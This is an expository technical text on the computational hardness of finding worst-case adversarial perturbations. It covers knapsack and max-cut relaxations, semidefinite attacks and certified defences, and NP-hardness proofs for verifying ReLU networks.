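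When the changes are few and large, rounding down the relaxed solution can lose most of the gain. For example, if two changes have gains of 2 and 100, they might use 1 and 100 units of a budget of 100. The first change has the higher gain per unit, so the relaxed solution includes all of it and 99% of the second, for a total gain of 101. Rounding down leaves a gain of 2, while the second change alone would have given 100.

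There is a simple remedy that guarantees at least half of the optimum:

1. Discard every change that costs more than the whole budget.
2. Solve the relaxation and round the fractional entry down.
3. Compare the result with making only the change that was fractional, and keep the better of the two.

Let R be the gain after rounding down and v the full gain of the fractional change. The sum R + v is at least the relaxed optimum, which is at least the true optimum, so the larger of R and v is at least half the true optimum. Both are gains of allowed solutions, so neither exceeds the true optimum. Their sum is therefore at most twice the true optimum, and the integrality gap after step 1 is at most 2.

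In the spam example, the procedure picks a gain of 8 over one of 5 and achieves 80% of the optimum. It can do almost as badly as the guarantee allows. With gains (52, 50, 50), costs (51, 50, 50) and a budget of 100, it picks a gain of 52 over one of 50, but making the last two changes together would gain 100.

### Dynamic programming when costs are small integers

If the costs are whole numbers, the attacker can find the exact optimum by filling in a table. Let M(i, b) be the largest gain possible using only the first i changes and a budget of b. Either the best solution leaves out change i, or it includes it and has b − cᵢ left for the earlier changes. So

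M(i, b) = max{ M(i − 1, b), M(i − 1, b − cᵢ) + vᵢ },

where the second option is available only if cᵢ ≤ b. For the spam example the table is:

| Changes considered | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| First two | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The last entry is the optimum. It is the sum of the third change's gain of 5 and the gain of 5 that the second change achieves with a budget of 2.

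This method, called dynamic programming, takes about nB steps. This is consistent with NP-hardness because adding one digit to B makes the table ten times as wide. The running time is polynomial in the value of B but exponential in the number of digits in B. Such algorithms are called pseudo-polynomial, and they are practical when the budget is a few hundred units but not when it has thirty digits.

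A related table gives a close approximation even for large costs. Let V be the largest gain of any change that fits within the budget. Rounding every gain down to a multiple of δV/n limits the table, which records the lowest cost of reaching each total gain, to at most about n²/δ columns. The rounding loses at most δV in total, so the selection achieves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the optimum. The number of steps grows as n³/δ, which is polynomial for any fixed accuracy. The knapsack problem is therefore one of the easier NP-hard problems to approximate.

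In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) apply dynamic programming to boosted ensembles, a widely used type of model that adds up the scores of many decision trees. Each tree compares features with thresholds until the input reaches a leaf, which gives the tree's score. Changing one feature usually affects several trees at once. Calzavara and colleagues train "large-spread" ensembles, in which the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature are more than twice the budget apart. An attacker can then use each feature against at most one tree, and the gains from different trees add up.

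For each tree, the attacker chooses at most one new leaf. For example, in one tree, one leaf raises the score by 0.6 but requires adding 5 to a feature, while another raises it by 0.1 and requires adding only 1 to a different feature. The dynamic programme fills in a table with one row per tree, comparing all the reachable leaves at each step. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the table is unnecessary because the attacker can take the best reachable leaf in every tree.

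Calzavara and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles under several norms, including ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. For ℓ1, they turn each number a in a subset-sum problem into a tree that adds a to the score once its own feature exceeds a. Attacking a tree then raises the score by almost the same amount as it raises the perturbation's ℓ1 norm, as in the hard instances above.

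Distances are not always whole numbers, so the method multiplies them by a power of ten. Each extra decimal place makes the table ten times as wide. Rounding the distances down and the budget up keeps the table small and gives an upper bound on the attacker's gain. This can flag a robust input as vulnerable, but it never misses an attack.

In Calzavara and colleagues' test on 500 inputs from a web-spam dataset under an ℓ0 budget, their program took 2 seconds on a large-spread ensemble, while a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) took 902 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. The difference reflects both a faster algorithm and a model designed to be easier to check, and that design reduced accuracy from 99% to 96% on this dataset. On handwritten digits with the smallest ℓ∞ budget, however, an existing verifier took 1 second on the ordinary ensemble, while the new program took 13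 seconds on the large-spread one. The researchers had no clear explanation for this.

### An ℓ2 budget with integer entries

Suppose now that all entries have the same step length, 1, and can move by any whole number of steps. Moving entry i by k steps in the direction of its gradient's sign adds k|gᵢ| to the linearised loss and k² to the squared ℓ2 norm. The squared norm is always a whole number, so the attacker can use a dynamic programme over the squared budget, R = ε² rounded down. Its rule is

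M(i, r) is the largest value of M(i − 1, r − k²) + k|gᵢ| over all whole numbers k ≥ 0 with k² ≤ r.

This takes about nR√R steps. A pixel in an 8-bit image can move by at most 255 levels, so R never has to exceed 255²n, and the running time is polynomial in the number of pixels. For a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image and a budget of 2 on the 0-to-1 scale, R is 510² = 260,100 and the method takes at most about 50 billion steps, which is slow compared with FGSM but feasible. If every entry is −1, 0 or 1, each change uses one unit of R and the top-B rule is enough.

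For example, let the gradient be (5, −4, 1) and the budget 2, so R = 4. The relaxed optimum is 12.96, at about (1.54, −1.23, 0.31). The nearest integer point, (2, −1, 0), has a squared norm of 5, which exceeds R. Rounding every entry towards zero gives (1, −1, 0), with a gain of 9. The best integer points, (2, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1), both have a gain of 10.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose all n gradient entries equal 1 and the ℓ2 budget is also 1. The relaxation sets every entry to 1/√n, for a gain of n × 1/√n = √n. An integer perturbation can have only one non-zero entry, so its gain is at most 1. If n is greater than 4, rounding the relaxed solution to the nearest integers gives no gain, because every entry is less than one half and becomes 0. With 10,000 entries, the relaxation gives 100, the integer optimum is 1 and rounding gives 0.

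The attacker can solve this problem by picking any entry, even though the integrality gap is large. The gap comes from the choice of relaxation, since an ℓ1 budget of 1 allows exactly the same integer perturbations and has a relaxed optimum of 1. Subset-sum instances can have a small gap even though the problem as a whole is NP-hard. With steps of 3, 5 and 6, the relaxed optimum is 10 and the true optimum is 9, a ratio of about 1.11. A tight relaxation can still help with individual instances, because many solvers use the relaxation to rule out candidates.

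### Several linear conditions at once

Attackers may have to satisfy more than one limit. A change to a program file might need to stay below a size limit, avoid conflicting settings and keep several totals consistent. With gains vᵢ and 0-or-1 choices uᵢ, the problem becomes

maximise v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ, subject to aⱼ₁u₁ + … + aⱼₙuₙ ≤ bⱼ for each condition j.

This is the general form of a 0-1 integer linear program. Any such program can be read as a linear attack in which the program's objective gives the gains and its constraints give the conditions. The attack is therefore as hard as integer programming in general.

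The problem can be hard even when the constraint coefficients are small and equal. Consider a network where each node is a possible change with a gain of 1, and each link joins two changes that exclude each other. A link between i and j requires uᵢ + uⱼ ≤ 1. For any allowed set of changes, the unused nodes touch every link, so they form a vertex cover. Making as many changes as possible is therefore the same as finding the smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard.

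If all n nodes are linked to each other, the attacker can make only one change, but setting every uᵢ to 1/2 gives the relaxation a value of n/2. The guarantee of one half for a single budget therefore does not hold here.

The problem is easier when there are few conditions. If there are m conditions besides the limits on single entries, a vertex of the relaxation has at most m fractional entries, by the same counting argument as before. If all the coefficients are non-negative, rounding down loses less than the sum of the m largest gains. Dynamic programming still works, but it needs a dimension for each condition, so five budgets of 100 units each would require about 10 billion cells for every change considered.

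Some large sets of conditions are easy to handle because of their structure. For example, if an image is divided into non-overlapping regions, each with its own limit on the number of changed pixels, the attacker can apply the top-B rule to each region separately.

### All-or-nothing choices in continuous problems

Knapsack problems can arise even when the perturbation can take any real value. Voráček and Hein study classifiers that store labelled example points, called prototypes, and give each input the label of the nearest one. They ask for the smallest perturbation that makes the input at least as close to a wrong prototype as to a right one. For a single pair of prototypes and no limit on the valid range, the number of steps depends on which norm measures the distance to the prototypes and which measures the perturbation:

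| Distance to prototypes | ℓ1 perturbation | ℓ2 perturbation | ℓ∞ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | order n log n |
| ℓ2 | order n | order n | order n |
| ℓ∞ | order n | order n log n | order n |

The ℓ2 row is easy because the points equally far from two prototypes form a flat boundary, so the problem is linear. With ℓ1 distances, a coordinate can behave like a switch. In the hard instances, the input starts at 0, and in each coordinate the right prototype lies a long way off, with the wrong one just beyond it. Moving towards them reduces both distances equally until the input reaches the right prototype. Between the two prototypes, the input gets closer to the wrong one and further from the right one, so the attacker has to make almost the whole move before gaining anything. Voráček and Hein choose the length of each move and the gap between the prototypes to reproduce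 the weights and values of any knapsack instance.

All three problems in the ℓ∞ row become NP-hard when the input must also be at least as close to the wrong prototype as to every right one and must stay between 0 and 1 in each coordinate.

A choice among several classifiers can have a similar effect. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019), a defender picks one of n linear classifiers, choosing classifier i with probability pᵢ. The attacker knows the probabilities but must choose a perturbation before the defender picks. Each classifier is either fooled or not, so the expected loss is the total probability of the classifiers that the perturbation fools.

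Perdomo and Singer prove by a reduction from subset sum that finding a perturbation with an expected loss of exactly B is NP-complete. In their construction, classifier i depends only on coordinate i and makes a mistake when that coordinate is above 0. An arbitrarily small perturbation can fool any chosen subset of classifiers, so the problem is to decide whether some of the classifiers' probabilities add up to B. Maximising the loss is trivial here, because the attacker can raise every coordinate slightly and fool all the classifiers. The proof therefore shows that hitting an exact loss is hard, which is not the attacker's usual goal.

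A small change to the construction makes maximisation hard as well. Suppose classifier i makes a mistake only when coordinate i exceeds √wᵢ, where wᵢ is a whole number. Fooling it uses just over wᵢ of the squared ℓ2 budget and gains pᵢ. With a squared budget of W + ½, the attacker again faces a knapsack problem with capacity W, since the extra ½ leaves room to cross the thresholds.

If the number of classifiers is fixed, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. Five classifiers with two labels each have at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations of answers, and the inputs that produce each combination form a convex region. The attacker can find the smallest perturbation that reaches each region and keep the best one within the budget. For larger sets, Perdomo and Singer replace the all-or-nothing loss with a convex one that measures how far each classifier is from misclassifying the input. Gradient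 descent solves this relaxation well when some perturbation within the budget fools every classifier.

An experiment compared exact computation with the relaxation on linear classifiers for handwritten digits, in both cases combining 30 perturbations into a randomised attack. Even the most accurate classifier in the set was right only 15% of the time against the exact perturbations, compared with 42% against those from the relaxation.

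## What changes when the loss is quadratic?

Even under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can no longer choose each entry separately once the effect of one change depends on the others. The simplest loss of this kind is quadratic. Adding the next term of the Taylor expansion to the linearised loss gives a rise of

g₁d₁ + … + gₙdₙ + ½ d′Hd,

where H is the symmetric table of second derivatives and d′Hd is the sum of Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ over all i and j. Suppose every entry must move by exactly one unit, so that dᵢ is −1 or 1. If Hᵢⱼ is positive, the attacker gains by moving entries i and j in the same direction, and if it is negative, by moving them in opposite directions. With three or more entries, it may be impossible to do this for every pair.

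### From maximum cut to an attack

The maximum-cut problem asks how to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest total weight. Each link between nodes i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ ≥ 0. To turn this into an attack, set the gradient g to zero, the diagonal of H to zero and every other entry to Hᵢⱼ = −wᵢⱼ. Let dᵢ = 1 put node i in one group and dᵢ = −1 put it in the other. A link between the groups then adds wᵢⱼ to the loss and a link within a group subtracts wᵢⱼ, so

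rise in loss = 2 × (weight of the cut) − (total weight of all links).

The total weight is fixed, so the worst-case perturbation gives the maximum cut. Goemans and Williamson (1995) recall in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* that maximum cut is NP-complete even when every weight is 1, although polynomial-time algorithms exist for special networks, such as those that can be drawn without crossing links. Computing the quadratic attack is therefore NP-hard, even though every change uses the same amount of the budget.

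### Why dropping the integer constraint does not help

Now let each dᵢ take any value between −1 and 1. If H has a zero diagonal, no term contains dᵢ², so the loss is linear in dᵢ when the other entries stay fixed. The attacker can therefore move d₁ to −1 or 1 without lowering the loss, then do the same with d₂, and so on. After n moves the perturbation is at a corner of the cube, and the loss is at least as high as at the start. So the maximum over the whole cube equals the maximum over its corners.

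For the top-B rule, the integer problem and its relaxation had the same optimum, which helped because the relaxation was an LP. With a quadratic loss, the equal optimum means that the relaxation is itself NP-hard. The argument still gives a way to round any fractional perturbation to an integer one that is at least as good.

When every dᵢ is −1 or 1, dᵢ² is 1, so changing the diagonal of H adds a constant to the loss and leaves the best integer perturbation the same. But in the relaxation, subtracting a large enough number from each diagonal entry makes the loss concave, so any local maximum is global and the continuous problem becomes easy. Its solution may lie far inside the cube, though, and the integer problem is as hard as before.

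### Building the semidefinite relaxation

A semidefinite relaxation replaces the numbers dᵢ by vectors. The construction has three steps:

1. Add an extra entry d₀, also −1 or 1, and replace each linear term gᵢdᵢ by gᵢd₀dᵢ. Every term is now a product of two entries, so flipping all the signs changes nothing, and we can always flip them to make d₀ = 1.
2. Replace each dᵢ by a vector vᵢ of length 1 in n + 1 dimensions, and each product dᵢdⱼ by the inner product vᵢ·vⱼ. Vectors that all point along or against v₀ reproduce the original perturbations, so the optimum cannot fall.
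3. Collect the inner products in a table X with entries Xᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ. The objective is linear in X. The constraints are that every diagonal entry is 1 and that X is positive semidefinite, meaning that z′Xz ≥ 0 for every vector z.

Any table that satisfies these constraints comes from some set of unit vectors, so step 3 introduces no error. The average of two allowed tables is also allowed, so every local maximum is also a global maximum. Algorithms for such semidefinite programs (SDPs) can come within any chosen error of the optimum in polynomial time.

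### Rounding with a random hyperplane

The vectors must still be rounded to signs. Goemans and Williamson draw a random direction r and set dᵢ = 1 if vᵢ·r ≥ 0 and dᵢ = −1 otherwise, so a random hyperplane through the origin divides the vectors into two groups. If there is a linear term, the attacker then flips all the signs when d₀ = −1.

The hyperplane separates two vectors with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. A link therefore adds wᵢⱼθ/π to the cut on average, and wᵢⱼ(1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxed optimum. The ratio of the first amount to the second is lowest at about 134 degrees, where it is still above 0.878. Since no weight is negative, the expected cut is at least 0.878 times the relaxed optimum, which is at least as large as the true optimum.

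Before this result, the best proven constant was one half, which assigning each node to a side of the cut by coin flip achieves on average. In preliminary tests on random networks, Goemans and Williamson usually found cuts at least 0.96 times the optimum.

### A triangle

For three entries, each +1 or −1, maximising −(d₁d₂ + d₂d₃ + d₃d₁) is the maximum-cut problem for three nodes that are all linked to each other. The value would be highest if every pair had opposite signs, but at least two of the three signs must agree. The value is −3 if all three agree and 1 otherwise, so the true maximum is 1.

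In the relaxation, three unit vectors in a plane can point 120 degrees apart, which makes each inner product −½ and the value 1.5. No other arrangement does better, because the squared length of v₁ + v₂ + v₃ cannot be negative and equals 3 plus twice the sum of the three inner products. The integrality gap is 1.5. Rounding still finds an optimal perturbation every time, because a line through the centre always leaves two of the vectors on one side and one on the other.

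FGSM fails on this problem because the gradient at d = 0 is zero in every entry. PGD started at zero would never move for the same reason, but starting it at a random point helps. At (0.1, 0.2, −0.3), for example, the signs of the gradient are (+, +, −), and a full step followed by clipping reaches (1, 1, −1), which is optimal. For FGSM, a small linear term can be worse than none. If g is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), FGSM returns (1, 1, 1), which lowers the loss by 2.7, while (1, 1, −1) would raise it by 1.1.

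The concave version of the triangle also gives the bound of 1.5. Setting each diagonal entry of H to −1 turns the loss into −½(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)², whose maximum over the cube is 0, and undoing the change adds 1.5. For problems without a linear term, by duality, the best bound from choosing the diagonal this way always equals the SDP's optimum.

### What the guarantees cover

The ratio of 0.878 applies to the weight of the cut, not to the rise in loss. In the triangle, the best cut is 2 and its relaxed value is 2.25, a ratio of 0.89, but the corresponding rises in loss are 1 and 1.5, a ratio of 0.67. In larger networks, this difference can make the guarantee useless to an attacker. With 100 nodes, all linked to each other with weight 1, the best cut contains 2,500 of the 4,950 links and raises the loss by 50. A cut of 0.878 × 2,500 = 2,195 links would satisfy the guarantee but lower the loss by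 560.

When H is positive semidefinite and there is no linear term, hyperplane rounding has a guarantee for the loss itself. After rounding, the average of dᵢdⱼ is 1 − 2θ/π, which equals (2/π) arcsin Xᵢⱼ. The series arcsin t = t + t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + … has only positive coefficients, and raising every entry of a positive semidefinite matrix to the same whole-number power leaves the matrix positive semidefinite. Since H is also positive semidefinite, the terms after the first cannot reduce the total. The expected rise in the loss is therefore at least 2/π, or about 0.64, of the relaxed optimum.

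The squared error of a linear model with several outputs has this structure. If e is the list of current errors and W the table of weights, the loss after a perturbation d is the squared length of e + Wd. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* points out that finding the exact worst case for linear regression requires maximising a convex function, which is not trivial. Adding a variable d₀ and writing the error as ed₀ + Wd makes the whole loss positive semidefinite in d₀ and d together. The ratio of 2/π then applies to the total squared error, including the part present before the attack.

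*Maximizing quadratic programs* (Charikar and Wirth, 2004) proves a ratio of order 1/log n for general H with a zero diagonal. The result also covers losses with a linear term, because the extra entry d₀ leaves the diagonal at zero. Hyperplane rounding is unreliable because some of the Hᵢⱼ are positive. Suppose a positive Hᵢⱼ makes the relaxation place two vectors only 0.1 radians apart. Rounding lowers their product from 0.995 to 0.936 on average, a drop more than ten times the relaxation's shortfall from 1. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, such drops can exceed the optimum.

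The logarithm comes from a different rounding method. Let r be a vector with independent standard normal entries, and let yᵢ = vᵢ·r. The average of yᵢyⱼ is vᵢ·vⱼ, so the average loss equals the relaxed optimum. But the yᵢ can lie outside the cube, and the largest of them is typically around √(2 ln n). Dividing all of them by a number of this size brings them inside the cube and divides every product yᵢyⱼ by something of order log n. The entries can then be moved to −1 or 1 one at a time without lowering the loss.

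Hardness results limit how much better an algorithm could do:

| Problem | Proven ratio | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cut, measured by the weight of the cut | 0.878 | 0.942 is NP-hard |
| Positive semidefinite H, no linear term | 0.64 | 0.942 is NP-hard |
| General H with zero diagonal | order 1/log n | no ratio better than order 1/(log n)ᶜ, for some c > 0, under a standard assumption |

Lecture notes from the University of Toronto credit 0.942 to Håstad (1997). The same figure applies to positive semidefinite H because adding each node's total link weight to the diagonal makes the maximum-cut matrix positive semidefinite and makes the loss equal to twice the cut's weight. If the unique games conjecture is true, 0.878 is the best possible ratio for maximum cut. The conjecture is an unproved assumption about how hard certain constraint problems are to approximate.

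*On Non-Approximability for Quadratic Programs* (Arora, Berger and colleagues, 2005) proves the result for general H, assuming that some problems in NP take longer than n to the power (log n)³ to solve. The SDP's integrality gap grows in proportion to log n, so no rounding method can be shown to achieve a better ratio by comparing its result with this relaxation. Arora and colleagues construct explicit instances where the gap is at least of order log n / log log n.

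Bilinear problems, where every product pairs an entry of one list with an entry of another, are easier to approximate. Their integrality gap never exceeds the Grothendieck constant. The constant's exact value is unknown, but it lies between 1.676 and about 1.782, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. *Towards computing the Grothendieck constant* shows that approximating these problems within any smaller factor than this constant is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture is true.

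### Finding adversarial examples by polynomial optimisation

In *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) apply these methods directly to polynomial threshold functions, which are classifiers that label an input 1 or −1 by the sign of a polynomial f. If the classifier labels x as y, a perturbation d succeeds as an attack when −y f(x + d) is positive. Finding an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ budget ε therefore means maximising a polynomial over a cube.

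An approximation ratio is of little use for finding adversarial examples. Suppose −y f(x) is −5 and the best perturbation raises it by 6, to 1. An algorithm that achieves half the rise reaches only −2, and the label stays the same. Awasthi and colleagues therefore require the algorithm to match the optimal value but let the perturbation be up to γ times the budget ε. Such an algorithm either finds an adversarial example within γε or proves that none exists within ε. If the nearest one lies between ε and γε, either outcome is possible.

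For degree-1 polynomials, which are linear classifiers, they get γ = 1 with the FGSM solution. For degree 2, they prove that γ can be a constant times √(log n), using an SDP with two changes from the one above. The vectors may be shorter than the budget, because f can have a non-zero diagonal and its maximum may lie inside the cube. The rounding also treats the direction of v₀ separately:

dᵢ = vᵢ·v₀ + (the part of vᵢ perpendicular to v₀)·r,

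where r is again a random normal vector. Keeping the first part fixed preserves the linear terms on average, and the random part does the same for the products, so the expected value of the polynomial equals the SDP's optimum. A single draw reaches this value with at least a constant probability, and repeated draws make failure unlikely. Each random part has a standard deviation of at most ε, so the largest of n entries is of order ε√(log n). For 784 pixels, √(2 ln n) is about 3.7, a substantial increase in the budget. The perturbation also has real-valued entries, so an attacker who needs whole pixel levels would have to round again.

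A factor better than √(log n) would be surprising. Without linear or diagonal terms, shrinking a perturbation by γ to fit the original budget divides the polynomial's value by γ². A better factor would therefore also improve the 1/log n ratio for general quadratic problems, where the known algorithms have not improved.

Awasthi and colleagues then use the attack to train classifiers. An algorithm picks a polynomial's coefficients, and the attack is used to search for a training example whose classification can still be changed. Each success rules out some of the possible coefficients. This works in polynomial time if some polynomial of the same degree resists every perturbation within ε. The trained classifier resists nearly all attacks within ε/γ, where γ is 1 for degree 1 and of order √(log n) for degree 2.

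They also prove a matching kind of hardness for degree 2. They build a set of about n² labelled points that forces any accurate degree-2 classifier to resemble a chosen hard polynomial. A single point would not be enough, even if checking the polynomial there is hard, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust at that point. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time, no efficient algorithm can always learn robust degree-2 classifiers while reducing the perturbation budget by less than the square root of the hardness factor for quadratic optimisation. If the budget may not be reduced at all, even keeping the error under attack below one quarter is hard.

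### The semidefinite attack compared with PGD

The same paper extends the attack to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, the attacker's objective becomes a linear function plus some absolute values and minus others. An added absolute value |t| is the maximum of ut over u between −1 and 1. Because t depends on the pixels, ut contains products of unknowns, which makes the objective quadratic. The subtracted absolute values need only linear constraints. The resulting SDP has one vector for each pixel and each hidden unit. Awasthi and colleagues prove no general value of γ for it; their guarantee would depend on properties of the SDP's solution that nobody can check in advance.

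They tested it on MNIST handwritten digits, using a network with 1,024 hidden units, and compared it with the PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues. To keep the rounded perturbations within the budget, they solved the SDP with only 7% of that budget when ε was 0.3 and 20% when ε was 0.01.

| ε | Images attacked | Semidefinite attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 random images where PGD succeeded | 297 |
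| 0.3 | 800 random images where PGD failed | 244 |
| 0.01 | All 138 images where PGD succeeded | 138 |
| 0.01 | 100 images where PGD failed, chosen for their close scores | 45 |

At ε = 0.3, the network had been trained to resist PGD. Of the sampled images where PGD failed, at least 30% did have an adversarial example that it missed. The 45% at the smaller budget does not describe typical images, because Awasthi and colleagues picked images with the smallest gap between the two highest scores. They targeted only the label with the second-highest score, so the full attack might have succeeded more often. But each SDP took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer. PGD could restart from many random points in that time, so a comparison at equal running times might favour PGD more.

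### Upper bounds from the same relaxation

An SDP can also show that no attack will succeed, which was its first use on neural networks. In *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) bounded the rise in the margin by ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient anywhere in the cube. FGSM uses the same formula with only the gradient at x. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on x only through the slopes of the hidden units, which lie between 0 and 1. Letting each slope vary freely within this range gives a quadratic problem, which they relaxed to an SDP.

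The quadratic problem multiplies the slopes by the signs of the gradient entries, so it is bilinear. By Grothendieck's inequality, the SDP overestimates the problem's optimum by a factor of less than 1.79. Any further looseness must come from letting the slopes vary independently of the input or from using the steepest gradient in the cube for the whole path.

The bound on the rise depends only on the network's weights, so one SDP for each pair of labels covers every image. Solving the SDPs for all ten digits took about eight hours. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained a network to keep the bound low. Its error on unmodified MNIST images was 4.2%, and they proved that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise it above 35%. They did not need to solve the SDP fully during training, because every candidate solution of its dual gives a valid upper bound.

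Later in 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, replaced the gradient bound with a description of the network itself. A ReLU unit with input t and output z satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ t and z(z − t) = 0. These conditions are linear or quadratic, so they fit into an SDP with any number of layers. The table compares the error that PGD caused with the proven upper limits on 1,000 test images, again with ε = 0.1:

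| How the network was trained | PGD error | Gradient SDP | LP bound | ReLU SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To lower the gradient SDP's bound | 15% | 35% | 97% | 20% |
| To lower the LP bound | 18% | 93% | 22% | 20% |
| On PGD attacks, with four layers | 9% | not applicable | 100% | 18% |

For the four-layer network, the true worst-case error on these images is therefore between 9% and 18%. Although none of the three networks had been trained for the ReLU SDP, it gave useful bounds on all of them because it captures how the hidden units vary together, whereas LP relaxations treat each unit separately. The SDP also needs explicit limits on the values in the hidden layers. Without them, its bound on the error rose above 90%. All these bounds hold for 8-bit images too.

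The solution now depended on the image, so Raghunathan and colleagues had to solve a new SDP for each one. This took about 25 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for the LP. The standard solvers of the time could not handle the larger SDPs that convolutional networks would have required.

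## Why is the problem hard for neural networks, and how do exact solvers handle it?

With a quadratic loss, the best direction for one entry depends on the other entries. The units of a neural network create a similar dependence. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes a weighted sum t of its inputs, usually plus a constant, and outputs z = max(0, t). The unit is active when t is positive and inactive when t is negative.

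If we fix which units are active, the network is linear, and each unit's state is a linear condition on the perturbation. Under an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 budget, an attacker who knew the right states could find the highest margin by solving one LP for each wrong label. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of states, and the attacker doesn't know which one contains the optimum.

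### Building logical clauses out of units

The proof that this search is NP-hard starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a set of clauses, each listing three true-or-false variables or their negations. A clause holds if at least one of them is true, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause hold.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, turn such a formula into a network. Let xⱼ be 1 if variable j is true and 0 if it is false, so that 1 − xⱼ represents its negation. A clause with items q₁, q₂ and q₃ then needs only one ReLU:

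y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three items are 0, y is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. The network's output is the sum of the y values, so it equals the number of clauses, m, only if every clause holds.

This already proves hardness for present-or-absent features. The attacker starts with every feature absent, may add any of them, and wants the highest output. A polynomial-time algorithm for this attack would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

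With continuous inputs, the output can be m even when no true-or-false assignment works. This happens when every variable is ½, because every item is then ½ too and each clause adds up to 1.5. Katz and colleagues try to prevent this with extra units. For a small number ε, they require max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, which is meant to keep x close to 0 or 1. However, both terms are 0 at x = ½, so the condition as printed still allows that value. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) accepts the overall result but finds and repairs flaws in the proof, including its treatment of continuous inputs.

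One simple repair uses the distance |x − ½|, which two ReLUs can compute as max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½). Between 0 and 1, this distance equals ½ only at the two ends. With k variables, let the output be

F(x) = y₁ + … + yₘ − (1 − 2|x₁ − ½|) − … − (1 − 2|xₖ − ½|).

Each y is at most 1 and each penalty is at least 0, so F reaches m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. An attacker who starts at (½, …, ½) with an ℓ∞ budget of ½ can set each input to any value from 0 to 1, so finding the worst-case perturbation decides 3-SAT. For the two clauses "a or b or not c" and "not a or not b or not c", F rises from −1 at the start to 2 at a = 1, b = 0, c = 1.

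Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also prove it for networks whose weights and biases are limited to one negative value, zero and one positive value.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, show that finding an attack that maximises a ReLU network's loss is NP-hard when each entry of the perturbation has its own upper and lower limit. Their proof relies on the reduction by Katz and colleagues and adds that an algorithm that finds the maximum loss also determines whether the loss can reach a given level.

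### Approximating the smallest perturbation

The knapsack problem is NP-hard but easy to approximate, so NP-hardness alone does not rule out a good approximate attack. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves a stronger hardness result for finding the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that changes a network's decision. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can certify a lower bound that is guaranteed to be within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true minimum, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows.

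The proof is a reduction from the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets, out of a given collection, that together contain every element. The clause network above shows how a perturbation can imitate a cover. Let each input start at 0 and represent one set, with 1 meaning that the attacker has chosen it. For each element e, one ReLU computes

cₑ = 1 − max(0, 1 − the sum of the inputs for the sets that contain e).

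Suppose the network's decision changes when every cₑ is 1. Each chosen set adds 1 to the ℓ1 norm, so the smallest perturbation with 0-or-1 entries that changes the decision gives the smallest cover. For example, with the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, the attacker needs two of the three. Continuous entries would allow half of each set, for a norm of 1.5, so the construction again needs penalty terms that exclude fractions.

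For set cover, the greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the set with the most uncovered elements comes within a factor of about ln m of the optimum for m elements. No polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better unless P = NP. For 10,000 elements, ln m is about 9.2, but the theorem describes how the factor grows and does not give an exact factor for any one network. It applies only to ℓ1 perturbations, and only to finding the smallest perturbation rather than the highest loss within a budget.

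### Hard instances and trained networks

The NP-hardness proofs use networks whose weights encode a logical formula or a collection of sets. Training is not designed to produce such weights, so exact worst-case perturbations may be much easier to find for trained networks. NP-hardness does not establish how often hard cases occur.

Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on 45 networks developed as a prototype for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex extends the simplex method for LPs by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match the value its input implies. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and guesses whether a ReLU is active only when repairs fail to fix a mismatch. In tests of the networks' safety properties, the number of nested guesses always stayed well below 300.

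For one of these networks, they asked whether any perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget could change the advice given to the pilot. The table shows three of the five starting points:

| Budget | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none exists, 57 s | none exists, 1 s | none exists, 6 s |
| 0.025 | none exists, 609 s | none exists, 53 s | none exists, 221 s |
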